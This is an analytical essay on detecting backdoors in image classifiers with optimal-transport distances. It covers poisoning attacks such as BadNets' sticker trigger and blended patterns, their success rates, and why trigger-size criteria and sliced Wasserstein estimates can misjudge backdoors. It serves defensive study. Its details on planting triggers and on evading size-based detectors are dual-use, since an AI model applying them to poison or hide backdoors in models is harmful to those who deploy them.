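# Can the size of an input shift tell a planted backdoor from a learned distinction?

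## Backdoors, clean models and optimal transport

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or some other property of the input, and it is usually small, such as a few pixels in the corner of a picture, a sticker on a road sign or a short phrase in a text. On other inputs the model behaves much like a clean model, one nobody tampered with, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

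Researchers have therefore looked for other possible signs of tampering, including the size of the change that triggers the behavior. If a tiny alteration sends nearly every picture of one class into another, while real members of the two classes look very different, the shortcut seems unlikely to have arisen by itself. Optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that measures how far one distribution must move to become another, quantifies both the alteration and the difference between the classes.

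### A sticker on a stop sign

Most of the early work on backdoors concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, computes a probability for each class, and outputs the class with the highest probability. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs through labeled images and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between outputs and labels. Developers then measure accuracy on a separate set of images. The classifier learns whatever regularities in the training images predict the labels, rather than following handwritten rules for recognizing a stop sign, for example, and an attacker can supply a regularity of their own.

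Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They considered a user who pays an outside party to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and checks only its accuracy before accepting it. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of training images with a yellow square on the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and labeled the altered stop signs as speed limits. Because the square predicts the label "speed limit" in the poisoned images, ordinary training builds the association into the weights. The square is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, which is the true class of the input, and speed limits are the target class, which is the class the model outputs when the trigger is present.

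An attacker wants the backdoored model to score high on two measures at once. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defenses, reports both, along with the share of triggered inputs that still receive their true label.

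Gu and colleagues built a backdoored network that was nearly as accurate as an untampered one on clean images, averaging 89.3% against 90.0%, but labeled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the backdoored network's clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above the untampered network's. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

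### Three causes of a flipped output

An examiner who receives a finished model may find that adding a small change to pictures of one class flips the output to another. Somebody may have planted that response, as with the yellow square, but there are also two innocent explanations.

A small change to an input may alter its correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. The correct output is then 5, so a model that still outputs 3 is wrong.

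Or the model may have an accidental weakness. The best-known kind gives rise to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly after training so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues describe these as bugs in non-malicious models. Sometimes one fixed pattern works on many images, much like a trigger. A clean model can also learn trigger-like shortcuts, called natural backdoors, from ordinary training data. Even in Gu and colleagues' untampered network, adding the yellow square to signs lowered average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

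Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, and O(x) the label that people would give x. Tramèr and colleagues call O the oracle. When a change to the input really alters the class, O changes and f should change too. When the model's response is planted or accidental, f changes but O does not. A person looking at the pictures can therefore identify the real class changes, but cannot tell a planted flip from an accidental one, because the two can be identical in both f and O.

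Backdoors and adversarial examples differ in the model's history. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes adversarial examples as attacks on models already in use, and backdoor poisoning as an attack that requires control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. An examiner who has only the finished model did not see how it was trained.

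TrojAI, a US government research program, addressed this situation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and began it in 2020. The program aimed to develop tools that inspect a trained model for hidden backdoors, since many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. A second phase, from 2022, added methods for removing backdoors. The evaluators built test sets containing 19,264 models in total, roughly half of them with backdoors, and competing research teams tried to identify which models had them.

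*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. It warns that if a network consistently misclassifies some category, an examiner may be unable to tell whether it contains a trojan or is badly trained. False positives were a major problem throughout the program, and adversarial examples made it worse, because a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either a trojan trigger or an adversarial example.

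The evaluators tried to keep the categories apart by making their models as accurate, and as resistant to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. Detectors still flagged ordinary errors, and the research teams had to build filters to discard them. These conditions were favorable because the evaluators knew which models were poisoned and had worked to suppress the look-alikes. Other models can leave far more room for confusion. In Wu and colleagues' baselines, which had no backdoors, one standard network architecture reached 98.11% accuracy on a set of 43 traffic-sign classes but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

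The question is whether geometry alone can distinguish a planted response from a real change of class or an accidental weakness. Geometry here means how far the change moves inputs and how far apart the real classes lie. Because a class is a population of images, the comparison requires a distance between populations.

### Transport cost

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) illustrates optimal transport with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds some raw material, each factory needs some, and the price of moving one unit depends on which warehouse it leaves and which factory it goes to. A transport plan specifies how much each warehouse sends to each factory, so that every warehouse is emptied and every factory is fully supplied. The transport cost is the total price of the cheapest plan.

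For classifiers, probability takes the place of the raw material. Let P be the distribution of inputs in the source class and Q the distribution in the target class. A plan is then a coupling: a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x, taken alone, follows P and y, taken alone, follows Q. There is always at least one, because one can draw x and y independently. The transport cost is

W(P, Q) = inf E|x − y|, over all couplings of P and Q.

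Here |x − y| is the distance between the two members of a pair, E is the average over pairs drawn from the coupling, and inf (the infimum) is the greatest lower bound on that average over all couplings, in practice the average distance under the best coupling. This quantity is also called the Wasserstein-1 distance or the Earth-Mover distance.

An example with one-number "images" shows the mechanics. Suppose the source class consists of the points 0 and 2, with half the probability on each, and the target class of 5 and 7, again half and half. Pair 0 with 5 and 2 with 7: each point moves 5, so the average is 5. The crossed pairing sends 0 to 7 and 2 to 5, distances of 7 and 3, which also average 5. Splitting the mass between the two plans changes nothing, so W = 5. (The tie occurs because every source point lies to the left of every target point.)

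If a trigger adds 0.5 to every source point, the points 0 and 2 become 0.5 and 2.5. Matching each point to its own shifted copy gives an average distance of 0.5. The crossed pairing moves 0 to 2.5 and 2 to 0.5, for an average of 2. The trigger's transport cost is the smaller average, 0.5. On a line, sorting finds the best plan without a search. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, proves that for two equal-sized sets of equally weighted points, matching them in sorted order is optimal whenever the cost is a strictly convex function of the difference. With plain distance, the sorted matching is still optimal, though other plans may tie with it.

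For images, too, a trigger defines a coupling that pairs each input with its triggered copy. The average size of the change is therefore an upper bound on the transport cost. For example, if half the points are at 0 and half are at 2, swapping the two values moves every point by 2 but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the transport cost is zero.

The trigger in the example costs a tenth of the class separation, the transport cost between the two real classes, and defenses that use the transport criterion count on a wide gap of this sort. But a shift of 0.5 is compatible with all three causes of a flip:

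- **Planted response.** Suppose the model outputs the target class at exactly 0.5 and 2.5 and otherwise divides the line at 3.5. No shifted source point comes near the dividing line, so the flips come from something extra in the model.
- **Accidental weakness.** A clean model that divides the line at 2.2 also labels all four original points correctly. Yet the shift carries 2 across to 2.5 and flips it, an attack success rate of 50% with no attacker.
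- **Real change of class.** If the target class really consisted of 0.5 and 2.5, a shift of 0.5 would be the entire difference between the classes, and a correct model would have to flip.

In the last case the classes are only 0.5 apart, so comparing the shift with the class separation would not suggest a backdoor, but a fixed limit on the size of the shift might. The model that divides the line at 2.2 is harder to distinguish from a backdoored one, because its classes are 5 apart and a shift of 0.5 flips its classification, the same figures as for the planted response.

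### The choice of ground cost

All these numbers depend on the ground cost |x − y|, the distance between two single inputs, which transport theory does not specify. Peyré and Cuturi describe optimal transport as lifting a distance between points to a distance between distributions, so any fault in the first distance carries over to the second. Euclidean distance is a common default, according to *The boundary method for semi-discrete optimal transport partitions and Wasserstein distance computation* (2017), but users can design a cost for their application.

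For images, the choice of distance can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. Gu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. We can compare a change like that, from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in one pixel, with a change of 0.01 in every pixel of the same 28-by-28 image.

| Ground cost | One pixel, black to white | All 784 pixels, by 0.01 |
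|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 1 | 784 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 7.84 |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 0.28 |
| Largest change in any pixel | 1 | 0.01 |

The single pixel is the smaller change by the first two measures but the larger by the last two, and by the last it is as large as a change can be. When a defender searches for small triggers, the choice of ground cost therefore determines which triggers count as small.

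None of these measures matches what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19, and showed that random noise of the same length left the bird visible. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Simple pixel distances fail that test. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since such a distance would let anyone label a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

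A defender with such a distance would hardly need the suspect model. The transport criterion requires much less, only a wide gap between the trigger's average transport cost and the average separation of the classes. That gap has to be confirmed for each pair of classes and each ground cost.

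## The claim that planted shifts are cheap and class differences are not

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, state the expected gap as a formal inequality. DHBE, short for data-free holistic backdoor erasing, is a method for removing backdoors from a finished model without any training data, and the inequality is its starting point. With P and Q again standing for the source-class and target-class distributions, let P′ be the distribution that results from adding the trigger to every source-class input. Proposition 4.1 of the paper is then

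W(P, P′) ≪ W(P, Q).

The left side of the inequality is the trigger's transport cost, and the right side is the class separation. The sign ≪ means "far smaller than", but Yan and colleagues do not specify a ratio. Their ground cost is the sum of absolute pixel changes.

### An assumption about attackers

Yan and colleagues support this proposition with an argument about attackers' motives, not a mathematical proof. They reason that attackers keep the alteration subtle so that nobody notices it, and the backdoored model must then react strongly to a small change. Some attackers change a few pixels a lot, as with a small square, and others change every pixel slightly, as with a faint watermark. Either way, the sum of absolute changes stays low. The inequality is a generalization about attackers who want to stay unnoticed. Nothing in the mathematics of transport, or in the way models learn,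 prevents an attacker from choosing a trigger that changes the image a lot.

How much the wish to avoid detection restrains an attacker depends on who might notice the attack, and when. In the threat model of *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the attacker stays undetected by keeping the model accurate on clean inputs, and can choose which pixels the trigger covers and how opaque it is. A customer who only measures accuracy on clean inputs never sees a triggered image, so avoiding detection this way doesn't limit the trigger's size.

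An attacker may also care more about hiding the poisoned training images than about hiding the inputs used later. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended a pattern faintly into training images so that people would overlook it, then used a stronger blend on the finished face-recognition model because success rose with opacity. In one setting, with a pattern of random pixel values, the attack succeeded 1.83% of the time at an opacity of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) did something similar with traffic signs, using a wave of lighter and darker stripes with an amplitude of 20 brightness levels out of 255 in the training images but 30 or more in use. P′ describes the images that the finished model receives, so the higher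 opacities and amplitudes matter for Proposition 4.1.

A trigger can also avoid suspicion by looking ordinary. The TrojAI evaluators planted triggers that recolor an entire image, for example with a sepia tone. A viewer can easily see the tone but has little reason to suspect sabotage. Reese and colleagues point out that these triggers also challenge the many detectors that look for a compact patch.

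Other researchers make smallness part of the definition. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function π that meets two conditions:

- the distance between π(x) and x is at most a small constant ε₁;
- the model outputs the target class on π(x) with probability at least 1 − ε₂, where ε₂ is also small.

This definition counts only small input changes as triggers, so a large change planted by an attacker cannot be a counterexample to the claim that triggers are small. The claim therefore carries no information about what attackers do. The definition also doesn't mention tampering or the correct label, so a clean model with an accidental weakness can have a "trigger" in this sense. Nor does it specify how to measure the size of a change. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that for some triggers, such as those that warp an image, it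 is not always possible to describe the distance by which the change is small.

### The two sides in numbers

Yan and colleagues estimated class separations in three standard image sets to show that the inequality is plausible. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 gray pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The exact Wasserstein distance is hard to compute at this size, so they approximated it with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the classes along many lines.

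| Image set | Closest pair of classes | Distance of closest pair | Mean distance over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 and 9 | 168.88 | 495.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | cat and dog | 282.76 | 869.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | leopard and tiger | 292.16 | 1,060.27 |

On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the distance between cats and dogs equals an average change of 0.092 in each of the 3,072 values, or about 23 brightness levels out of 255. A trigger that covers the whole image stays below this distance if it changes the values by less than 0.092 on average.

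For the trigger side, Yan and colleagues give upper bounds, based on how far the triggered copies lie from their originals. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* gives one formula for patches and blends alike. Let p be the trigger pattern, α its opacity, and m a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. Rearranged, the formula for the triggered image is

x + α · m · (p − x),

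applied to each value separately. Both p and x lie between 0 and 1, so no value moves by more than α, and the total change is at most α times the number of values under the mask. For an opaque patch of h by w pixels in C color channels, that gives h × w × C. For a blend over a whole image of H by W pixels, it gives α × H × W × C.

The next table lists the bounds from *DHBE* and their values for CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues don't specify the strengths of the wave and the blend, so the table uses an amplitude of 20 levels for the wave, as Barni and colleagues did in training, and an opacity of 0.1 for the blend, the weakest that Chen and colleagues tried on a finished model.

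| Trigger | General upper bound | Example | Bound on CIFAR-10 | Share of cat–dog distance | Share of mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | one value | 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Square patch | h × w × C | 3 by 3 | 27 | 10% | 3% |
| Square patch | h × w × C | 5 by 5 | 75 | 27% | 9% |
| Square patch | h × w × C | 10 by 10 | 300 | 106% | 34% |
| Two-bit steganography | 3/255 × H × W × C | all values | 36 | 13% | 4% |
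| Sinusoidal wave of amplitude Δ | Δ/√2 × H × W × C | Δ = 20/255 | 170 | 60% | 20% |
| Watermark or reflection | opacity × H × W × C | opacity 0.1 | 307 | 109% | 35% |

(The bound of 1 for a single pixel holds for gray images. In a color image, one pixel can change by up to 3. Two-bit steganography hides a message in the two lowest binary digits of each value, which changes the value by at most 3 levels out of 255.)

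The claim fits small patches and hidden bits well. Yan and colleagues tested their repair method on squares 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide, all of which shift the input by little compared with the distance between even the closest pair of classes. They say a square would have to grow to about 10 by 10 pixels to match the cat–dog distance, and that anyone could easily discover a trigger of that size. This is reasonable for squares, but it does not apply to changes spread across the whole picture. Chen and colleagues found a random pattern hard to notice even at an opacity of 0.2, where the upper bound on the size of the shift is 614, more than twice the cat–dog distance.

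The measured size of a blend also depends on the choice of ground cost. Abad and colleagues use the blend as their example of a small perturbation because, at opacity α, no pixel value changes by more than α. At an opacity of 0.1, the largest change in any value is therefore at most 0.1, but the sum of the changes can reach 307.

### How tight the bounds are

The trigger's actual shift may be smaller than the cat–dog distance even when its upper bound is larger. The bounds assume that the trigger pushes every value it covers from one extreme to the other, which rarely happens in real images. A white 3-by-3 patch on a mid-gray background moves each value by only 0.5, for a total of 13.5 instead of 27. The best coupling may also give a smaller distance than pairing each image with its own triggered copy.

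A lower bound narrows the range. Under any coupling, the average distance moved is at least the distance between the average image before and the average image after:

W(P, P′) ≥ |mean of P′ − mean of P|.

If the trigger adds the same pattern to every image, the two bounds are equal. Each image shifts by exactly that pattern, so the average image does too. The transport cost is then the size of the pattern, apart from the effect of clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1.

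Barni and colleagues' wave is a trigger of this sort. The average absolute height of a sinusoid is 2Δ/π, slightly less than the Δ/√2 in the table. At an amplitude of 20 levels, the wave therefore shifts an image of CIFAR-10's size by about 153, or 54% of the distance between cats and dogs, which is hardly "far smaller". At 40 levels, which Barni and colleagues also used on a finished model, the shift is about 307, which exceeds the cat–dog distance. Their traffic-sign images also had 3,072 values each, though the distances between classes of signs may differ from those in CIFAR-10.

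A similar calculation works for the random blend. If the pattern's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average difference from any fixed value is between 0.25 (for mid-gray) and 0.5 (for black or white). Both bounds then lie between 0.25 × α × 3,072 and 0.5 × α × 3,072. At an opacity of 0.1, the transport cost is between about 77 and 154, below the 307 in the table. At 0.5, the opacity that gave Chen and colleagues a success rate of 97.43%, it is at least 384, so a trigger of that strength would have a higher transport cost than the difference between cats and dogs under any coupling. Chen and colleagues worked with faces, so this calculation applies their opacity to CIFAR-10 but not their success rate.

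Whether Proposition 4.1 holds therefore depends on the pair of classes as well as the trigger. The wave of 20 levels shifts an input by over half the cat–dog distance, but by only 18% of the mean distance in CIFAR-10. An examiner who uses the mean to set a threshold will count most of these triggers as small shifts, including some that are large for the pair of classes in question.

Measurements of actual attacks vary just as widely. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the average Euclidean length of several triggers on CIFAR-10. A patch averaged 2.37 and a sinusoid 2.72, nearly equal under this ground cost, although the sinusoid is much larger than a small patch when measured by the sum of absolute changes. A composite trigger, which mixes two ordinary images into one, averaged 17.37, over seven times the patch,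 and still reached an attack success rate of 86.69% at the highest poisoning level tested. These lengths cannot be added to the table above because its class distances use a different ground cost, but they show that planted triggers do not have one typical size.

### From cheap triggers to planted flips

If Proposition 4.1 held for every planted backdoor, an examiner who knew of a backdoor could infer that its trigger was a small shift. In practice, the examiner has found a small shift that flips the output and wants to know whether somebody planted that response. Under the transport criterion, a flip is planted if the shift causing it is far smaller than the class separation. This rule is the converse of the proposition, so it could be false even if the proposition were true.

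To infer a backdoor from a flip caused by a small input shift, the examiner must also assume that flips from small shifts seldom have any other cause. This assumption amounts to two claims about the innocent explanations for a flip.

- Clean models seldom have accidental weaknesses that let a cheap shift send much of one class to a single wrong class.
- Cheap shifts seldom change the correct label.

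Both claims are about untampered models and the classes themselves, so a survey of attackers' habits can't support them. Neither is safe to assume. Reese and colleagues report that models often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Yan and colleagues themselves warn that classes may differ only slightly in fine-grained tasks such as face recognition.

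The accuracy of the inference also depends on how common backdoors are. If a small shift can flip every backdoored model, as the proposition would lead one to expect, it might also flip 5% of clean models by accident. In a test set of 1,000 models, half of them backdoored, the criterion would then flag 525 models, of which 500, or about 95%, are backdoored. In a sample of 1,000 models from a public repository, only 10 of them backdoored, it would flag about 60, of which 10, or 17%, are backdoored. The proposition is equally true in both collections. Roughly half the models in TrojAI's test sets had backdoors, so those sets resemble the first collection.

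Yan and colleagues go further than their proposition when they write that they can "distinguish the backdoor reactions from normal reactions" by describing how the output changes across the input space. Their repair method does not need the full converse, that every strong response to a small change comes from a backdoor. It dampens strong responses to small changes in general, which weakens any planted response and does no harm when the response is an accidental weakness. The repair does damage only where a small change rightly alters the label, because the model then loses a distinction it should make. A detector used to accuse a supplier of tampering needs much more evidence than a repair because it must also rule out accidental weaknesses.

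There is one further conclusion that the inequality does support. Transport costs obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

W(P, Q) ≤ W(P, P′) + W(P′, Q).

If cats and dogs are 282.76 apart and a 3-by-3 patch moves the cats by at most 27, the patched cats are still at least 255.76 away from the dogs. Images changed by a small trigger therefore remain, as a population, far from the target class.

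The distance between populations does not determine the label of any single image, since an image can belong to a class and still look unlike most of its members. A small shift therefore does not prove that the target label is wrong. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. The size of that edit is at most 20, about 12% of the smallest class distance that Yan and colleagues found in MNIST. In relative terms, it is about as small as two-bit steganography in CIFAR-10, yet "5" is the correct output.

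### The trivial trigger

Tang and colleagues ran into the question of correct labels while trying to define a backdoor. Let A be the function that adds the trigger, t the target class, f_b the backdoored model, and f_P a benign model that outputs the true label. The usual definition, which they attribute to a long line of earlier work, is

f_b(A(x)) = t, where t ≠ f_P(x).

In words, the model outputs the target class on the triggered input, which is not the true class of the original input. Tang and colleagues point out that a trivial function A satisfies this definition. Suppose A ignores the input and returns a genuine image of the target class. Given a photograph of a cat, A returns a photograph of a dog, and the model correctly outputs "dog". Under the definition, even a flawless, untampered model would count as backdoored.

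Tang and colleagues therefore add a condition:

f_b(A(x)) = t, where f_P(x) ≠ t and f_P(A(x)) ≠ t.

A benign model must not output the target class on either the original input or the triggered input. The photograph of the dog fails the new condition because "dog" is the right answer for it.

A limit on size would also exclude a function A that replaces each cat with a dog drawn at random from the target class. P′ is then the same distribution as Q, so the trigger's transport distance equals the distance between the classes, which is large. But a size limit would not exclude an A that edits each handwritten 3 just enough to make it a 5. If changing 20 pixels is enough, the shift is small and the output flips, but the new output is correct. Only the condition on f_P(A(x)) excludes this case, because a benign model would output "5" too.

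That condition requires someone to judge the correct output on A(x). A person can look at the edited digit, or a trusted model can classify it, but W(P, P′) and W(P, Q) do not determine the correct output. They measure how far the images moved and how far apart the classes are, and both can be the same whether the edited digits still read as 3s or have become 5s. An examiner who applies the transport criterion without checking the images is in effect assuming that the label has not changed.

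Even the corrected definition does not distinguish a planted response from an accidental one. In the earlier one-number example, a clean model with its dividing line at 2.2 outputs the target class when a shift of 0.5 moves an input from 2 to 2.5. If 2.5 still belongs to the source class, this flip meets every condition in the corrected definition, although no attacker was involved. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that somebody has infected f_b, but an examiner does not know whether anyone has infected the model.

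The difficulty remains if a real clean model replaces the ideal f_P. Suppose the examiner trains a second model on trusted data and uses it as the benign reference. If this model happens to have the same accidental weakness, it outputs the target class on A(x) and the flip no longer counts as a backdoor, but if its boundary is at 3.5 instead, the flip does count. The verdict on the suspect model then depends on which reference the examiner trained. Tang and colleagues use a trained benign model this way to estimate their measure, the backdoor distance between two tasks, and they acknowledge that real benign models may give very different outputs for similar inputs.

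## Measuring how far apart two classes are

The class separation W(P, Q) is a distance between populations, such as all possible cat photographs and all possible dog photographs. An examiner has only a sample of each. The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats the samples as if they were the whole classes and matches them so that the average distance between matched points is as small as possible.

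### From samples to populations

With n images per class, the calculation begins with a table of n² distances, one for each pairing of a cat with a dog. A linear program, a standard method for minimizing a total under fixed constraints, then finds the matching with the lowest average distance. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) reports that the running time grows roughly as n³ log n, so doubling the number of images multiplies the work by more than eight. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the table has 25 million entries and the program needs on the order of a trillion steps. A computer can manage that for all 45 pairs of classes, but the running time soon becomes impractical for larger collections.

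The bigger difficulty, which a faster computer would not remove, is that the exact distance between the samples can be far from the distance between the classes. Let Pₙ be a random sample of n images from P. The distance W(P, Pₙ) measures how poorly the sample represents its class. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, recount Dudley's 1968 result that if P has a density on a space of d dimensions, the expected value of W(P, Pₙ) shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). For bounded distributions in more than two dimensions, it also shrinks no slower. Halving the error at this rate takes 2^d times as many images. That is eight times as many in three dimensions, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 the factor has 925 digits.

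Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so photographs fill only part of the space of pixel values. Weed and Bach therefore replace d with an intrinsic dimension. They count the balls of diameter ε needed to cover nearly all of the distribution. If that number grows like ε^(−s) as ε shrinks, the error falls at a rate of about n^(−1/s). They also show that the error can fall much faster for small samples than for large ones. Still, if a class of photographs had an intrinsic dimension of 30, halving the error would eventually take a billion times as many images.

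Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, proved that no method of estimating the distance beats the rate n^(−1/d) by more than a logarithmic factor unless it assumes something about how the two distributions differ. On average, the plug-in estimate is never below the true distance, so small samples make classes look farther apart than they are.

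### Two classes that differ in one pixel

An artificial example shows how large this error can be. Suppose an image has 3,072 gray pixels. In both classes, 3,071 of them take independent random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining pixel is always 0 in the source class and always 1 in the target class.

The true transport cost is 1. One coupling pairs each source image with a target image that has the same background, so only the special pixel changes. No coupling can have a lower cost, because that pixel has to go from 0 to 1 in every image.

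If we draw 1,000 images from each class and match them, no two backgrounds coincide, so the ideal partner of a source image is never in the target sample. Two independent values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which puts two unrelated backgrounds about 1,024 apart. The standard deviation of these distances is about 13, so having 1,000 partners to choose from reduces the distance only slightly. Under the best matching, the average distance between partners is still about 990, and the backgrounds account for 989 of that.

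The examiner can discover this by taking a second sample of 1,000 images from the source class and matching it with the first. The true distance is 0, but the measured distance is about 989, which is the within-class baseline. Subtracting this baseline from 990 recovers the true separation of 1, to within a few tenths.

A trigger that turns one of the background pixels white changes that pixel by 0.5 on average, and its true transport cost is also 0.5.

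| Comparison | True transport cost | Estimate from 1,000 images on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Source class and target class | 1 | about 990 |
| Source class and a second sample of it | 0 | about 989 |
| Source images and triggered copies of other source images | 0.5 | about 989 |
| Source images and their own triggered copies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows describe the same trigger. Pairing each image with its own triggered copy cancels the background exactly, and the sample size hardly matters. Two classes can't be paired this way, because no dog is the counterpart of a particular cat. An examiner who compares the paired figure for the trigger with the unpaired figure for the classes would get distances of 0.5 and 990. The inequality W(P, P′) ≪ W(P, Q) would then seem to hold by a factor of nearly 2,000, when the true factor is 2.

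Subtraction works neatly here because both classes have the same kind of background. With real classes, cats may vary more than dogs, and the best matching between cats and dogs may have little in common with the best matching among cats, so the baseline is a reference level instead of an exact correction. A gap between classes that is well above both classes' baselines is evidence of a real difference. Without a baseline, the gap could be mostly variety within the classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) similarly lists the range of distances between single images within each class beside the range between classes. Yan and colleagues list only distances between classes.

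### Project, sort, average

The sliced Wasserstein distance, which Yan and colleagues used, avoids the linear program by reducing images to single numbers. Nguyen traces the idea to work in computer graphics in 2011. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Project.** Pick a random direction, meaning a list of 3,072 weights whose squares add up to 1. Multiply each pixel value of an image by its weight and add up the results, so that every image becomes one number.
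2. **Sort.** Put the numbers for each class in order and match smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on. The average difference is the exact transport cost on the line.
3. **Average.** Repeat with many random directions and take the mean.

Sorting takes time of order n log n, so it is fast even for large samples. The result is a lower bound on the full distance, provided that the full distance is computed from Euclidean distances between images. As *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, projecting any coupling of the two classes yields a coupling of the projected numbers. Since projection never lengthens a distance, the best matching on the line gives a distance no larger than the best matching of the images.

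In high dimensions the bound is very low. Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, worked out the exact ratio for the case where one distribution is a shifted copy of the other:

sliced distance / full distance = 2Γ(d/2) / ((d − 1) √π Γ((d − 1)/2)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ratio is 1/2 in three dimensions and approaches √(2/(πd)) as d grows. At 3,072 dimensions it is about 1/69. *Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Kolouri, Nadjahi and colleagues, 2019) explains that in high dimensions nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the classes differ, so most projections preserve little of the difference. Averaging over directions shrinks the distance between every pair of points in a coupling by the same factor, so at 3,072 dimensions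 the sliced distance between any two classes is at most about 1/69 of the full Euclidean distance.

In the one-pixel example, the target class is a shifted copy of the source class, so the true sliced distance is 1/69, or 0.014. Two samples of 1,000 images from the same class would be farther apart than that, at about 0.017. Slicing therefore also needs a within-class baseline. But the sampling noise shrinks as 1/√n, as is usual in one dimension, so 100,000 images per class would reduce it to about 0.0017.

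No single factor converts a sliced distance into the sum of absolute pixel changes. Shifting one pixel by 1 gives a sum of 1, which is 69 times the sliced distance. Shifting all 3,072 pixels by 0.01 gives a sum of 30.7, which is about 3,850 times the sliced distance of 0.008.

This matters for the distances that Yan and colleagues report, such as 282.76 between cats and dogs. They define these distances as sums of absolute pixel changes but approximate them with the method of Kolouri and colleagues. The paper and its appendices do not give the pixel scale, the number of images or directions, or any conversion. The instructions published with their code cover only training and repairing models.

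The figures are too large to be ordinary sliced distances in pixel units. Two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most √3,072, or 55.4, apart in Euclidean distance, so the sliced distance between two classes is at most 55.4/69, or 0.8. With values from 0 to 255, the maximum is about 203, still below 282.76. Yan and colleagues may have multiplied by some factor, reported a squared distance without taking its square root, or used a variant of the method. Comparing a trigger's summed pixel changes with 282.76 makes sense only if that unstated step put the two on the same scale. The ordering of the class pairs is probably more reliable than any ratio between a trigger and a class distance.

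### Variants of slicing

One remedy for uninformative directions is the max-sliced distance, which uses only the direction along which the two projected classes differ most. For the one-pixel classes, that direction is the special pixel, so the max-sliced distance is 1, the same as the full distance.

But the search can easily mistake noise for a difference. With 1,000 images per class, two samples of the same class have average images about 0.7 apart in Euclidean distance, so projecting onto the line through those averages gives a max-sliced distance of at least 0.7. Niles-Weed and Rigollet study this approach for distributions that differ only within a few dimensions, which they call the spiked transport model. The one-pixel classes fit this model because they differ in a single dimension. For them, the expected error is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√n and √(d log n / n). For d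 = 3,072, the second term is about 4.6 with a thousand images and 0.2 with a million. This bound shrinks much faster than n^(−1/d), but they also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve it in general.

Kolouri and colleagues also replace the straight projections with curved ones, which can capture complicated shapes with fewer slices. Other variants, which Nguyen and colleagues call lifted, apply the matching found on the line to the original images. This matching is valid but rarely the best one, so the average distance between matched images is an upper bound on the full distance. Nguyen and colleagues predict the full distance from several lower and upper bounds, using weights fitted to pairs of distributions whose exact distance they had computed.

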